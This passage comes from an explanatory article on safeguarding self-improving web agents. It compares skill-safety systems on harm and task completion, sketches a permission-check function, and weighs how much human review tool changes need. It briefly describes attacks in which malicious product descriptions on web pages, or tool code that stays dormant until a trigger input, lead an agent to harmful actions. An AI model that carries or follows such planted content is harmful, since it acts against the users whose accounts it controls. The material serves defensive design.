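| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
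| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve kept usefulness within 0.4 points during the learning phase, the figure given in the abstract, but the completion rate fell by 12.7 points in the new session. SecureClaw, which audits the agent with fixed rules, was almost as safe, with harm in seven tasks compared with six for SafeEvolve, and it completed 29 more tasks. SafeEvolve's advantage is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which might matter more on tasks where those skills are easier to trigger.

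### Limiting what a tool can do

Permissions can contain flaws that a reviewer misses. A price sorter only needs to read an address and return another one, so the harness can run its code without access to the network, files or passwords. It can also check the action that comes back:

```python
def release(action, page, tool):
    """Decide what to do with a Decision tool's action."""
    if destination(action, page) not in tool.sites:
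        return "block"                     # leads to another website
    if changes_account(action, page):
        return "ask the user"              # orders, votes, posts, deletions
    return "run"
```

The first check is simple for an action that loads an address. The second is harder because `click [1582]` doesn't show what the button does. The harness has to look up element 1582 on the page, and even then, a button that completes a purchase may be labeled only "Continue". If the button's effect is still unclear, it is safer to ask the user.

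Trying the tool on a copy of the site first prevents its mistakes from reaching real accounts. Making a copy is easy with WebArena's sites but often impossible with someone else's online shop. A trial can also miss malicious code, which, as Shao and colleagues note, may stay inactive until it receives a particular input.

It also helps to keep a record of where each tool came from. For the lamp shop's sorter, it might look like this:

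| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failed run | Chose a $14 lamp and missed the $9 one on page 3 |
| Successful run | Sorted by price, then chose the first lamp |
| Cause | No quick way to sort a whole category |
| Versions | 1: cheapest first; 2: either direction |
| Permissions | Load category pages in this shop |
| Approval | Reviewer, date and test results |

A reviewer can use the record of the runs behind each tool to check whether its code does more than the failure called for. If someone later discovers a malicious product description, the reviewer can also use the record to find every tool based on a run that visited that page. SafeEvolve keeps a similar history for its skills. When Mao and colleagues stopped it from linking harmful outcomes to the skills involved, harm on benign tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%, though harm in the new session stayed at 4.0%.

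### The case for less review

A person could review Recon-Act's eleven tools in an afternoon or less, but reading SkillWeaver's roughly 440 tools for WebArena would take more than 70 hours at ten minutes per tool, and much of that time would go to tools the agent never calls. Until someone approves a good repair, the agent also keeps failing the tasks that the repair would fix.

Reviewers may also start to approve changes by habit. If only 2% of changes are harmful, someone who approves everything without reading will be right 98% of the time and may feel that the process is working. A longer queue makes careful reading even less likely.

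A model may do some checks as well as another person. In Mao and colleagues' study, three people labelled 450 of the runs. The independent model judge agreed with the majority on 93.6% of them, while the people agreed with each other 93.8% of the time. But these runs were already finished, and predicting harm from a tool's code is harder. Lloyd also suggests replacing the human reviewer with an automated grader when the goal is clear enough.

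Huo and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which of an agent's decisions need review before they are carried out, which need it afterwards and which need none. Seven of Recon-Act's tools only sort lists or open pages, so automatic tests and occasional spot checks would probably be enough. The two Hint tools need a little more care because they can pass a stranger's text to the model. A person should review the two voting tools before release, and the harness should ask the user before each vote unless the request clearly specified the post.
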